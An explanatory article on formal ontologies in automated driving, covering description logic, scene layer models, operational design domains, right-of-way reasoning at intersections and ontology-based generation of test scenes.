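# Ontologies of traffic rules, road scenes and operational design domains in automated driving

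## What an ontology is and what automated driving needs from it

In computer science, an ontology is a set of definitions for one part of the world, written in a formal logic from which a program can draw conclusions. Researchers in automated driving have built ontologies of traffic rules, road scenes and the conditions in which a vehicle can drive itself. *A Survey on Knowledge Graph-based Methods for Automated Driving* (Luettin, Monka and colleagues, 2022) adopts a common definition of an ontology as a "formal and explicit specification of a shared conceptualization". The requirement that it be shared is the important one for driving, where the survey found separate ontologies for vehicles, drivers, route planning and traffic situations, many of them limited to a particular use.

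An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task, at least under some conditions. This corresponds to Level 3 and above on the 0-to-5 scale maintained by the engineering society SAE International. Many people have to agree on what such a system should do, but they have different ideas of the same things. To a lawyer, a pedestrian crossing is a place where the traffic code gives people on foot priority. To someone labelling camera images, it is a set of white stripes. The map represents it as a polygon, and the planning software represents it as a condition for slowing down. These descriptions usually agree, but they can conflict when snow covers the stripes or when a cyclist rides across instead of walking.

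The same problem can affect the evidence that a vehicle is safe. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr et al., 2022) describes a safety argument that rests on how often a perception system misses pedestrians. That rate depends on what the people who labelled the test data counted as a pedestrian. If they left out children on scooters but the requirements include them, the rate is accurate for the pedestrians they labelled but is not the rate the safety argument needs.

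ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), covers hazards that arise while every component works as built, for instance because a sensor cannot make out its surroundings. Better definitions might remove one of the causes it covers, an insufficient specification.

### A bicyclist in formal logic

Westhofen and colleagues define a bicyclist in A.U.T.O., their ontology of city traffic, in one line:

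Bicyclist ≡ Human ⊓ ∃rides.Bicycle

The symbol ⊓ means "and", and ∃rides.Bicycle stands for everything that rides at least one bicycle. The line therefore means that bicyclists are exactly the humans who ride a bicycle. Human, Bicycle and Bicyclist are classes, or sets of things, and "rides" is a relation between two things. General statements like this line are called axioms, and together they make up the T-Box (the "terminological" part of an ontology).

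The A-Box, the "assertional" part, contains statements about particular things. Suppose it contains three: Anna is a human, b1 is a bicycle, and Anna rides b1. A reasoner, a program that works out what follows from an ontology, then infers that Anna is a bicyclist.

If the axiom used ⊑ ("is a kind of") instead of ≡, it would say only that every bicyclist is a human who rides a bicycle. The reasoner could then infer from "Anna is a bicyclist" that she is a human, but it could not infer that she is a bicyclist from the fact that she is a human who rides a bicycle. A plain taxonomy is weaker still. It is a tree of categories that places bicyclists under humans and humans under road users, but it doesn't state what makes someone a bicyclist, so a program cannot use it to classify Anna as a bicyclist.

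An ontology has to leave some concepts without a formal definition. A.U.T.O. equates "rides" with "mounted" and leaves "mounted" as a basic concept, described in ordinary words (something physically and stably touches another object) but with no further axiom. A person or image-processing software has to decide from the data whether "mounted" applies before any logical reasoning can start.

Most automotive ontologies use a description logic. This is a family of logics that give up some of the expressive power of ordinary first-order logic, and in return most of them are decidable: a program can always reach an answer in finite time, though in the worst case that time is very long. OWL, the Web Ontology Language, is the standard language for writing such ontologies as computer files. Its current version, OWL 2, still has gaps that matter on the road. A class definition in it cannot compare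 the speeds of two different vehicles, for example. The Semantic Web Rule Language (SWRL) adds if-then rules with variables, which can:

Vehicle(v) ∧ Bicyclist(b) ∧ speed(v, x) ∧ speed(b, y) ∧ x > y → faster_than(v, b)

This means that if v is a vehicle with speed x, b is a bicyclist with speed y, and x is greater than y, then v is faster than b. Variables also make it possible to follow one cyclist from one moment to the next, and Westhofen and colleagues use rules to do this.

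### Four questions for a reasoner

Reasoners are used to answer a few standard questions, which two more axioms are enough to illustrate: a bicycle is a kind of vehicle, and a pedestrian is a human who rides no vehicle.

A reasoner can check whether a class contradicts itself. The class of pedestrians who are also bicyclists does, because its members would have to ride a vehicle and ride none. The reasoner proves that this class is empty, written Pedestrian ⊓ Bicyclist ⊑ ⊥. An empty class causes no inconsistency as long as nothing is asserted to belong to it. But if the A-Box records that Anna is a pedestrian and that she rides b1, the whole ontology becomes inconsistent. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the reasoner's answers are worthless until someone corrects the entry.

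A reasoner can also test for subsumption, which means that every member of one class also belongs to another. If an ontology defines a vehicle user as a human who rides some vehicle, the reasoner can infer that every bicyclist is a vehicle user, even though no axiom states this directly. Human readers can easily miss such relations in an ontology with hundreds of classes.

Equivalence is most directly relevant to the problem of shared meaning. For example, if a test laboratory's own file defines a cyclist as a human mounted on a bicycle, the reasoner can prove that the laboratory's cyclists and A.U.T.O.'s bicyclists are the same people, because A.U.T.O. equates riding with being mounted. If the laboratory also required a helmet, the proof would fail, and the two teams would know that they needed to discuss their definitions. The proof depends on both files using "mounted" and "bicycle" in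 the same way, which the software cannot check on its own.

A membership check, as in the example of Anna, determines whether an individual belongs to a class. Most of the work on recorded traffic consists of repeating this check many times.

### Not detected does not mean not there

If the perception software reports only three parked cars and an engineer asks the reasoner whether the scene contains a pedestrian, the answer is "unknown", because the reasoner cannot prove that there is one or that there isn't.

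Under the open-world assumption, a statement counts as false only if its negation follows from the ontology. If neither the statement nor its negation follows, it counts as unknown. In symbols, O ⊭ α does not imply O ⊨ ¬α, where O is the ontology, α is a statement and ⊨ means "entails". Most databases instead treat anything they don't list as false, just as a railway timetable that lists no train at 14:10 means there is no train at 14:10. Westhofen and colleagues prefer the open-world assumption for streets because perception systems miss things. Their example is a person in a carnival costume whose odd shape the detector fails to recognize, so a program that treated undetected objects as absent would report an empty road.

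The open-world assumption makes many traffic rules harder to apply, because they depend on something being absent. In Germany, traffic from the right has priority at a junction where no sign or signal regulates priority. To apply this rule, a reasoner must be able to derive that there is no sign, and it can't do so merely because the A-Box lists none. The absence has to follow from explicit statements. For example, if the three cars are stated to be the only road users in the scene and an axiom says that no car is a pedestrian, the reasoner can conclude that there are no pedestrians. But someone has to be entitled to state that the list is complete. The definition of a scene that *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) adopts from earlier work allows a complete description only in simulation, and calls any description of the real world "incomplete, incorrect, uncertain".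 The open-world assumption helps with incompleteness but not with incorrect facts. If the detector mistakes a shadow for a bicycle, the reasoner will accept the bicycle as a fact and draw conclusions from it.

### Scenes, scenarios and layers

In automated driving, a "scene" is a snapshot of the surroundings, including the fixed scenery, everything that can move, and the relations among them. A "scenario" is a development over time through a sequence of scenes. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) traces both definitions to Ulbrich and colleagues and notes that ISO 21448 has standardised them with slightly different wording. Both definitions remain in use, for example in *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026).

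Earlier authors had defined a "concrete scenario" in words, as one with a fixed value for every parameter. Neurohr and colleagues point out that this leaves open whether the values fix only the starting conditions or the whole course of events. They therefore define a concrete scenario as a function C: T → S, which assigns a scene from the set S to each moment in a time span T. In their example, a single road user starts at position (−50, 100) and moves with constant velocity (10, −5) for 20 seconds. The function gives its position at every moment, such as (50, 50) after ten seconds. They use a separate term for a description that gives only the starting conditions and leaves the rest to a simulator's models of the road users.

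Neither definition specifies what an engineer should put into a scene. Many projects therefore use a layer model, which sorts the contents of a scene into numbered groups. Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) describe its development in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*. Schuldt's original model had four layers. Bagschik and colleagues separated the road from its signs and markings and gave temporary changes their own layer, bringing the total to five. Bock and colleagues added a sixth layer for digital information. Scholtes and colleagues then rearranged the model for cities, where far more objects stand beside the road than beside a motorway.

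| Layer | Five-layer model (motorways) | Six-layer model (cities) | Example from the city model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shape and layout of the road | Road network and traffic guidance objects | A lane, a stop line, a traffic light as an object |
| 2 | Signs, markings and barriers | Roadside structures | A building, a guardrail |
| 3 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | A roadwork sign, a fallen tree |
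| 4 | Objects and their manoeuvres | Dynamic objects | A cyclist, a parked car |
| 5 | Environment | Environmental conditions | Rain, an icy road surface |
| 6 | (none) | Digital information | The light now showing red, a radio message between cars |

The traffic light appears twice in the city model because its position is fixed but its colour changes. Scholtes and colleagues put the colour in layer 6 even when the light has no radio link, reasoning that its controller holds the state as digital information. A tree belongs to layer 2 while it stands, to layer 4 while it is falling, and to layer 3 if it is already lying across the road when the scenario begins.

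Even in these models, the meanings of terms vary. A speed limit sign is a layer 2 object in the five-layer model and a layer 1 object in the city model, so a request for "all of layer 2" means different things in the two models. The word "temporary" in layer 3 was also hard to define. Bagschik and colleagues had set the threshold at one day. Scholtes and colleagues consulted German regulations and found a handbook with a category for temporary road markings that last longer than 180 days, and building rules that require a special permit after three months in one place. They recommended deciding case by case.

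Scholtes and colleagues call their six-layer model a flat, informal taxonomy and leave the formal version to later work, a task A.U.T.O. took up. They exclude goals, values and norms because the layers should describe only what an observer could physically see. The meaning of a sign is defined outside the model, in the German traffic code and the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals. An ontology that implements only the six layers can therefore represent a cyclist on a pedestrian crossing in full detail, but not who must give way.

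### Operating conditions and the safety case

No present system can drive everywhere. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, including weather, region, time of day, road type and traffic. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that SAE's standard definition leaves terms such as "operating condition" and "restriction" unexplained, and offers a mathematical version. Shakeri defines the operational domain as the set of all possible combinations of values of the relevant attributes, and a vehicle's ODD as a subset of it. In Shakeri's example, the attributes are road type, presence of pedestrians and speed, and the ODD consists of the combinations in which the road is a motorway, no pedestrian is present and the speed is below 60 km/h.

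ISO 34503, the standard on describing ODDs, defines two related terms. The target operational domain is the set of conditions in which people expect the system to operate, whatever its design, and the current operational domain (COD) is the set of conditions around the vehicle at this moment. For example, a city might order a shuttle designed for dry roads to use in its old town. The ODD excludes rain, but the target operational domain includes it, because the old town gets rain. When it starts to rain, the COD is no longer within the ODD, and the shuttle has to stop safely or hand over control. According to ISO (2023), a scenario also includes the behaviour of the traffic participants, with events and triggers.

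Not every vocabulary makes these distinctions. An EU-funded vocabulary for automated mobility, in FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), lists "current operational domain" and "target operational domain" as known synonyms of ODD. An engineer who treated them as synonyms would lose the distinction between the conditions a vehicle is in and the conditions it is designed for, which is needed to check whether the vehicle is inside its ODD.

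This vocabulary eventually has to support a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases have recently gained legal weight. On June 24, 2026, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle regulations adopted its first global rules for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules are built around a safety-case approach. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the earlier draft, a manufacturer has to show that it has defined safety objectives, identified and mitigated hazards, and validated the system sufficiently for its intended scope. Each of these requires agreed definitions. For example, a manufacturer cannot show that it has tested a vehicle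 enough for its ODD if the test team and the design team disagree about what the ODD contains.

### Consistent, correct, complete

An ontology can be good in three ways, and a safety case needs to distinguish them because software can verify only some of them.

Consistency means that the axioms and statements do not contradict one another, which a reasoner can check on its own. Other tools can check an ODD for consistency. *VeriODD* (2025) presents a program that passes an ODD to a solver to look for contradictions, or passes it together with a COD to check whether the present conditions satisfy the ODD.

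Correctness means that the definitions match what they are supposed to describe, such as a statute, an engineer's intention or the street itself. No reasoner can check this, because it works only from the axioms. Mismatches are easy to introduce. In Shakeri's motorway example, the text allows the system to operate at speeds up to 60 km/h, but the formula requires a speed below 60. A car travelling at exactly 60 km/h therefore meets the written condition but violates the formula. The formula is still consistent, so a reasoner would not detect the error.

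The pedestrian crossing in A.U.T.O. has a similar problem. Westhofen and colleagues start from an agreed verbal description, an area with official white stripes, but the axiom they derive from it requires a rectangle to which sign 350 of the German traffic code applies. Sign 350 is the upright blue sign, whereas the stripes are sign 293. If the blue sign has been knocked over, or the crossing is slanted and not rectangular, the reasoner will not classify it as a crossing, though any driver would recognise it. The wording for "mounted", by contrast, is too broad. Read literally, stable physical contact with a bicycle includes a person pushing it by the handlebars, whom German law treats as a pedestrian. The definition needs to get this case right because a cyclist has priority on the crossing only after dismounting. These errors in a research prototype can be fixed, but finding them took a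 reader who knew the traffic code, and a consistency check would not have detected any of them.

Completeness means that nothing relevant is missing, and a reasoner can check part of this automatically. Westhofen and colleagues give the example of asking whether right turns and left turns together cover every scenario. The reasoner correctly fails to prove this, because vehicles also drive straight on. If an engineer then adds an axiom that every scenario is a left turn, a right turn or a drive straight ahead, the reasoner can prove that these three categories cover every scenario, even though they omit a lorry reversing out of a driveway. The reasoner only checks the categories against what the ontology states, so people still need to use data to judge whether the ontology itself leaves something out.

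Westhofen and colleagues argue that an ontology of risk factors can approach completeness over time, assuming that the number of such factors is finite and that each leaves traces in recorded data. ISO, by contrast, states that in all practical cases an ODD definition will not cover every operating condition that can occur where the vehicle is deployed. It therefore calls for the vehicle to have a fallback manoeuvre ready for when it leaves its ODD.

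## Working out right of way at intersections

To determine who has priority at an intersection, an automated car needs information about which lanes there are, where each one leads and which one it is in. The first ontologies for use inside a vehicle covered this information. Westhofen and colleagues trace them back to RONNY, the Road Network Ontology, and to AnnieWAY, a converted Volkswagen Passat that reached the final of the 2007 Urban Challenge. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held this competition for driverless cars in a mock town in California.

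RONNY was a research project at the University of Karlsruhe, in a lab that had AnnieWAY as one of its two test cars, and it was far too slow for a race. In the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a different kind of program determined when AnnieWAY could go. *Team AnnieWAY's Autonomous System for the DARPA Urban Challenge 2007*, by Kammel, Ziegler and colleagues, describes a hierarchical state machine that planned manoeuvres according to California traffic law. A state machine is always in one of a fixed set of states, such as waiting at a stop line, and moves to another when certain conditions hold.

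### Filling in what the camera misses

City intersections are difficult for cameras because traffic hides the markings and a large part of the intersection lies outside the camera's view. Hummel (2009), in *Description Logic for Scene Understanding at the Example of Urban Road Intersections*, proposed filling the gaps with general knowledge about road layouts, which RONNY contains in the form of axioms. For an earlier version, Hummel, Thiemann and Lulcheva (2008), in *Scene Understanding of Urban Road Intersections with Description Logic*, wrote axioms such as this one:

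RightTurnLane ⊑ ∀hasEastNeighbor.RightTurnLane

The symbol ∀ limits what a relation can link to, and "east" here means to the right of a driver approaching the junction, so the line means that only right-turn lanes can lie to the right of a right-turn lane.

In one of their examples, a digital map showed a road with four lanes. The positioning system identified the road the car was on, but not the lane. The camera software detected a straight-ahead arrow, a kerb and a lane marking. From this the reasoner could find the lane:

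1. This type of arrow appears only on car lanes, so the car is in a car lane.
2. This type of marking borders a cycle lane, so there is a cycle lane to the right.
3. Cycle lanes never lie side by side, so any lane further to the right would be a car lane.
4. A cycle lane never runs between two lanes that lead in the same direction, so that further lane would have to be a right-turn lane.
5. The road on the right is one-way towards the junction, so nobody may turn into it and there can be no right-turn lane.
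6. The cycle lane is therefore the outermost lane, and the car is in the second lane from the right.

The example is less impressive than it looks, because the team had already assigned the car to its lane by hand to align the camera data with the map. It still shows how a reasoner can combine pieces of evidence that are inconclusive on their own.

Hummel later tested RONNY on 23 real intersections, most of them around a busy hub in Karlsruhe. Hummel added the number of lanes to the map by hand and simulated the recognition of marking types, which the lab's software could not yet do. Two intersections contradicted the ontology because one axiom required every lane to continue across the intersection, but a cycle lane left the road there. Limiting the axiom to car lanes fixed both cases.

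Computation was a bigger problem, because the reasoner finished for only four of the 23 intersections before it ran out of time or memory. When Hummel dropped the question of which lane the car was in, the reasoner finished for ten. It gave no wrong answers for these ten, although this depends on correct input, and it left many questions unanswered. For example, it identified 12 of the 14 straight-ahead lanes, but could determine whether a lane was open to bicycles for only 9 of 42 lanes.

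Reasoning about an intersection of medium complexity took about an hour. Its description used around 50 classes, 30 relations and 600 statements about particular things. Hummel concluded that the reasoners of the time could not also handle the legal traffic rules.

### From facts to a duty to yield

Two years later, Hülsen, Zöllner and Weiss (2011) took up the legal rules in *Traffic intersection situation description ontology for advanced driver assistance*. They presented an ontology with classes for vehicles, roads, lanes, intersections, traffic signs and traffic lights. The work came from the car parts supplier Bosch and was meant for systems that assist a human driver. Lippert, Glatzki and Winner (2022), in *Behavior-Semantic Scenery Description (BSSD) of Road Networks for Automated Driving*, note that the ontology's relations include "isRightOf" and "hasRightOfWay", which link roads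 and crossings as well as road users.

As Westhofen and colleagues point out, the system combined description logic with if-then rules. The rules are necessary for right of way because a duty to yield involves two vehicles, the two roads they are on and the intersection where those roads meet. An axiom in the kind of description logic that RONNY used cannot relate all five.

Suppose that a car approaches a crossing from the south and wants to drive straight on, while a van approaches from the east. The crossing has no signs or lights, so the German rule that traffic from the right has priority applies. The following facts and rule are a simplified illustration of how such a system works, not a copy of the Bosch ontology. The A-Box contains seven facts:

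UnregulatedCrossing(j), hasArm(j, south), hasArm(j, east), isRightOf(east, south), on(car, south), on(van, east), pathsCross(car, van)

The traffic rule can then take this form:

UnregulatedCrossing(j) ∧ hasArm(j, r) ∧ hasArm(j, s) ∧ isRightOf(s, r) ∧ on(x, r) ∧ on(y, s) ∧ pathsCross(x, y) → hasToYieldTo(x, y)

Every condition is true when x is the car, y the van, r the southern arm and s the eastern arm, so the reasoner infers hasToYieldTo(car, van). If an axiom states that "hasRightOfWay" is the inverse of "hasToYieldTo", it also infers that the van has right of way over the car. It can't infer that the van must yield to the car, because the car is on the southern arm and the van has the northern arm on its right.

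Most of the difficulty lies in two of the seven facts. Other software has to supply pathsCross(car, van), which depends on where both drivers want to go. If the car turned right instead, the paths would not cross and neither vehicle would have to yield.

The other difficult fact is that the crossing is unregulated. An ontology can define this class as follows:

UnregulatedCrossing ≡ Crossing ⊓ ∀hasArm.¬∃hasControl.PriorityControl

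The symbol ¬ means "not", and PriorityControl covers signs and lights that regulate priority. Because of the open-world assumption, the A-Box must also state that these are all the arms and that none has such a sign or light. Hummel and colleagues handled a similar problem by adding upper limits, such as at most as many lanes in the scene as the map lists. The statement that no arm has such a sign would need support from either the map or a camera with a clear view of every arm.

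Now suppose the car gets closer and the camera detects a give-way sign on the eastern arm that a tree had hidden. In classical logic, a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion. Hummel lists this property, called monotonicity, among the main drawbacks of description logic for interpreting scenes. If the software adds the sign to the A-Box but keeps the earlier statement that the eastern arm has no sign, the ontology becomes inconsistent. The software has to delete that statement and then run the reasoner again.

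A follow-up published four months later, *Asynchronous real-time framework for knowledge-based intersection assistance* (2011), calls reasoning "time expensive" and describes a workaround. A traffic simulation with sensor data ran in very short cycles, while the knowledge base updated separately at its own pace. Functions that warned the driver or defused a dangerous situation could query the knowledge base once the reasoner had finished. In tests on sample intersection functions, this was fast enough for real-time use.

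But this arrangement hides the delay more than it removes it. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres per second, so a one-second-old answer describes the scene when the car was about 14 metres further back. This matters little for working out which road has priority, but more for working out whether there is still a van to yield to.

### Traffic regulations as exchangeable modules

Hummel first tried to take RONNY's axioms from official German guidelines for road design. The guidelines lacked many common-sense rules and contained much that was irrelevant, so Hummel wrote the axioms from general reflection instead. By contrast, *Ontology-based traffic scene modeling, traffic regulations dependent situational awareness and decision-making* (Buechel, Hinz and colleagues, 2017) derives its decision rules directly from traffic regulations and matches the concepts in its ontology to those in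 the regulations. This makes it easier for a reviewer to compare a rule with the law behind it.

Their system worked out who had priority and used the result to decide what the automated vehicle should do. The ontology is modular, so developers can replace one country's rules with another's and keep the description of roads and vehicles. According to Lippert and colleagues, the ontology builds roads from lane segments and markings and attaches regulations such as national speed limits directly to road segments.

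Buechel and colleagues evaluated the method on a series of traffic scenarios that built up from basic cases to city intersections, police officers directing traffic and trams crossing the road. Police officers are a demanding case for a rule-based system because, in German law, their signals override traffic lights, lights override priority signs, and signs override the rule about traffic from the right. That last rule therefore applies only when there is no officer, light or sign. The evaluation tested the rules on situations the developers had thought of, so it could not measure how often unanticipated situations would arise on real streets.

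### Small ontologies, one scene at a time

Westhofen and colleagues explain that Hülsen and colleagues designed their system for use while driving, so they limited its reasoning to abstract concepts, a reduced ontology and one scene at a time. Each restriction saves computing time.

One reason is that reasoners may have to try several alternatives. When an axiom states that a lane is for turning left, turning right or driving straight on, and the facts don't settle which, the reasoner tries one option and moves on to the next if it meets a contradiction. With 20 independent questions with two possible answers each, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Reasoners avoid trying most of them, but a single additional axiom can still make a problem unmanageable. During development, Hummel sometimes waited several hours before a memory overflow showed that a new axiom had done this.

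The number of facts also grows faster than the number of objects, because many facts describe pairs. Thirty objects form 435 pairs, and sixty form 1,770. If the system had to keep the last five seconds of scenes, at ten per second, it would have fifty sets of these facts to consider instead of one.

In *Integration of Ontological Scene Representation and Logic-Based Reasoning*, Fuchs, Rass and Kyamakya used an ontology to describe the scene but passed the traffic rules to a separate logic programming system. In *Ontology based Scene Creation for the Development of Automated Vehicles*, Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer (2017) review two systems that ran in test cars. Armand and colleagues applied SWRL rules to sensor data to infer, for instance, that a vehicle had to slow down, and showed that this could work in real time. Ulbrich and colleagues programmed their ontology in C++ for the test car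 Leonie, which used it to make decisions while driving.

The reasoner works with abstract concepts, so numbers stay outside the ontology. Other software measures the distance to the van and decides whether the van counts as "approaching", and the reasoner receives only the result. If the threshold is wrong, the inferred duty to yield will be wrong too, and inspecting the traffic rules will not reveal the cause.

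Reasoning about one scene at a time leaves out anything that depends on what happened before. At an all-way stop in California, drivers go in the order they arrived, which a snapshot of four waiting cars does not show. AnnieWAY's state machine could in principle handle this rule because state machines can record earlier events. A scene-based ontology needs another component to add a fact such as arrivedBefore(car, van). A snapshot also cannot distinguish a van that is braking to let someone through from one that has been parked for an hour, unless it includes the van's speed history.

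Hummel's figure of one hour reflects the computers and reasoners of 2009 and shouldn't be taken as a limit today, but later researchers have often changed the task instead of running the same one faster. Westhofen and colleagues reason over whole scenarios, but they do so on recorded traffic during development, so the reasoning doesn't have to run in real time. Researchers have also turned to temporal logics, which are designed for statements about order and duration. *A Hybrid Tactical Decision-Making Approach in Automated Driving* still uses an ontology to interpret the situation, but uses its output to train the driving decisions by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, so the traffic rules inform the decisions but no longer determine them by deduction.

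### Storing the limits in the map

Signs and road layouts rarely change between trips, so a car that works out the priority rule at the same intersection on every trip repeats the same computation. The Behavior-Semantic Scenery Description (BSSD) by Lippert and colleagues avoids this by storing the result in the map in advance.

The BSSD divides a road network into sections called atomic behaviour spaces. A section usually corresponds to a stretch of one lane and ends wherever the rules change. For each section, and for each of the two directions in which a vehicle might drive through it, the map stores four attributes:

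- **Speed:** the maximum speed and, where there is one, the minimum speed, with any conditions such as time of day.
- **Boundary:** whether a vehicle may cross the entry line and the left and right edges. The possible values are allowed, conditional, prohibited and physically not possible.
- **Reservation:** which types of road user have priority in the section, with links to the lanes or pavements they may come from.
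- **Overtake:** whether overtaking is permitted.

These attributes describe the legal limits, not what the car should do within them. They cover only local rules, which come from the road layout, signs and markings at a particular place. Lippert and colleagues leave out general duties, such as avoiding collisions, and limits due to poor visibility or a slippery road.

They tried out the format on two places in Darmstadt. At the first, a T-junction, a car turns right from a priority road into a side road. At the second, a road crosses a marked pedestrian crossing. The two places look very different, but their stored limits overlap:

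| Attribute | Right turn at the T-junction | Pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | At most 30 km/h | At most 50 km/h |
| Entry line | Cross only if traffic ahead is not at a standstill | Cross only if traffic ahead is not at a standstill |
| Left and right edges | Crossing prohibited | Cross only if traffic is not at a standstill |
| Reservation | Pedestrians have priority | Pedestrians have priority |
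| Overtaking | Permitted | Prohibited |

In both places, the car must yield to pedestrians and not stop in their way. Lippert and colleagues argue that developers could therefore reuse the same test criteria for both, which would be hard to see from a description of kerbs and stripes. A car could also use the map to plan around a fault, for example by choosing a route without this right turn if it lost the ability to yield to pedestrians.

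Lippert and colleagues added the BSSD to maps in the Lanelet2 format and converted road sections in Darmstadt and Karlsruhe without difficulty. They acknowledge that a few examples do not prove the format can represent every road and leave that question to later research.

### Reasoning in the car or in advance

In the crossing with the car and the van, a BSSD map would store a link from the car's path through the crossing to the eastern arm. On arrival, the car would look up this link and check whether a vehicle was coming from that arm, without running the rule about traffic from the right. It would still have to check conditions that change, such as whether a traffic light is working or whether there is room on the far side, but these checks are simpler than a search through alternatives.

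The two designs can also work together, with a map maker using rules like those of Hülsen and colleagues to generate the reservation links before the car sets out. Even if each intersection took an hour, as with RONNY, one computer could process 500 intersections in three weeks, which would be acceptable for a shuttle service in one district. Lippert and colleagues have already built one version of the BSSD as an ontology, without road geometry.

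If right of way is worked out in advance and stored in a map, the map has to be kept correct. When a council installs a give-way sign on one arm of a crossing, the limits can change on the other arms as well, and someone has to find and update every affected section. A system that reasons in the car can add a newly detected sign as a fact and derive the new duties, provided that it also removes outdated statements. If the law changes, an ontology may need one new rule, while a BSSD map may need changes at thousands of places.

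A car that works out right of way on board still depends on maps. RONNY took its roads and driving directions from one. Kammel and colleagues found that digital maps were often out of date or only roughly accurate, and AnnieWAY used detected lane markings to correct the offset. The BSSD is more exposed to such errors, because one of its requirements is a road network with the same possible routes as the real one. However, its contents are easier to check at any one place, because an inspector at the junction can compare the map with the road and the traffic code without tracing a chain of deductions.

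The two designs represent other road users differently. Hülsen and colleagues include individual vehicles in the A-Box, so the reasoner can conclude that a particular car has to yield to a particular van. A BSSD map contains only types of road user and the places they may come from, so the car's other software has to detect whether anyone is there. The map also can't include police officers like those in Buechel and colleagues' scenarios, since nobody knows in advance where an officer will stand. In the Darmstadt T-junction, a fence keeps pedestrians from crossing before the turn, so the map gives them no priority there. If someone climbs over the fence, the car must rely on the general duty to avoid a collision, which the BSSD leaves to other parts of the system.

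An automated car that knows who has priority may also still not know what other drivers will do. If four cars reach an unregulated crossing at the same moment and all want to drive straight on, each has another car on its right. Under the rule worked through above, all four would have to yield, and a BSSD map would link each path to an occupied road. German law resolves this by requiring drivers to give up their priority when the situation demands it, and by allowing others to rely on this only once they have reached an understanding with the driver giving way. In practice one driver waves and another goes, so an automated car would need to recognise the wave and know whom it was meant for.

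## Generating test scenes and scenarios from written knowledge

The right-of-way ontologies started from a scene that sensors or maps had already described. Engineers can also use an ontology to generate scenes for testing a vehicle. A program takes the ontology's definitions (the T-Box) and lists the scenes they allow, writing each one as a separate A-Box.

Testing automated vehicles only on the road would take too long. *From Functional to Logical Scenarios* (Menzel, Bagschik and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate by Wachenfeld and Winner that an automated vehicle would have to drive 6.62 billion kilometres to show, with a 50% chance of success, that it is twice as good as a human driver. Developers therefore want to run selected scenarios in simulation and need a systematic way to select them.

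Bagschik and colleagues first generated scenes by combining database entries, as part of a hazard analysis for an unmanned vehicle that drives along the hard shoulder to protect roadworks. Many of the scenes were physically impossible or made no sense, because the database did not record which entries could go together. The team had to write exceptions into the program, for example about which operating mode the vehicle could use on which part of the hard shoulder. Reviewers could not easily see these assumptions, so the team moved to an ontology, where it could state them explicitly.

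### From a road design manual to an ontology

German motorways follow official construction guidelines, which prescribe standard cross-sections. The one called RQ 31 has two lanes and a hard shoulder in each direction, and RQ 36 has three lanes. The ontology has a class for each cross-section and for parts such as lanes, hard shoulders and crash barriers. Relations such as "consists_of" and "has_optional" link them, with exact numbers where the guidelines give them. In description logic, the rule about lanes could look like this:

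RQ36 ⊑ =3 consists_of.Lane

This means that every RQ 36 carriageway has exactly three lanes.

The guidelines are incomplete, so experts add what they know about how the parts depend on each other, such as that a speed limit for a single lane requires at least three lanes in that direction. The description of the vehicle's function then narrows the ontology. A vehicle that works only on the hard shoulder does not need scenes without one, but Bagschik and colleagues want developers to record that exclusion so a reviewer can find it later.

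The motorway ontology had 284 classes, 762 logical axioms and 75 if-then rules. It followed the five-layer model, but layer 3, which covers temporary changes such as roadworks, was left for later.

### How the program builds a scene

1. The program goes through every combination of mandatory and optional road parts that the ontology allows and writes each one to its own A-Box. At this stage, the A-Box states only which parts exist.
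2. A reasoner arranges the parts by inferring which ones are directly to the left or right of each other, in front or behind.
3. The program divides each lane into a chosen number of positions and distributes a chosen number of vehicles over them in every possible way. It drops duplicates: swapping two cars changes nothing, but swapping a car and a lorry gives a new scene.
4. The reasoner infers what each vehicle could do next. The options are to follow, approach, fall back, change lanes to the left or right, or start from a standstill. A vehicle can move left, for example, if there is a lane on its left and the positions beside it and diagonally ahead in that lane are free.
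5. The program removes forbidden combinations, such as a lorry overtaking where a sign prohibits it, or two vehicles moving into the same position.
6. It combines the remaining scenes with a list of weather conditions.

For one three-lane motorway in good weather, with three vehicles and three positions per lane, this produced 1,016 scenes. If the vehicles are all cars, they can be placed on the nine positions in 84 ways, so each placement allows about twelve combinations of manoeuvres on average. Keeping duplicates would have more than tripled the number of scenes.

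Bagschik and colleagues separately generated 652 road setups with two, three or four lanes and different traffic rules, without adding traffic to them. If each setup allowed about 1,000 scenes, there would be roughly 650,000 scenes for one kind of weather. A computer simulating one minute of each in real time would need about 15 months.

### A small count

A smaller road, with invented numbers, shows how options multiply and how constraints remove some of the results. Suppose two cars are on a motorway with two lanes and two positions in each lane. There are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to place the cars, and each car has four possible manoeuvres (follow its lane, approach the car ahead, change left, change right). This gives 12 × 4 × 4 = 192 scenes. Half of these are duplicates because the cars are interchangeable, which leaves 96.

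Now suppose that a car can approach only if there is another car ahead in its lane, and can change lanes only if the positions beside it and diagonally ahead in the other lane are free. A car can always follow its lane. Only 18 scenes remain:

| Positions of the two cars | Options for each car | Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the left lane | Rear car 3, front car 2 | 6 |
| Both in the right lane | Rear car 3, front car 2 | 6 |
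| Side by side, both in front positions | 1 each | 1 |
| Side by side, both in rear positions | 1 each | 1 |
| Left lane in front, right lane behind | Front car 2, rear car 1 | 2 |
| Right lane in front, left lane behind | Front car 2, rear car 1 | 2 |

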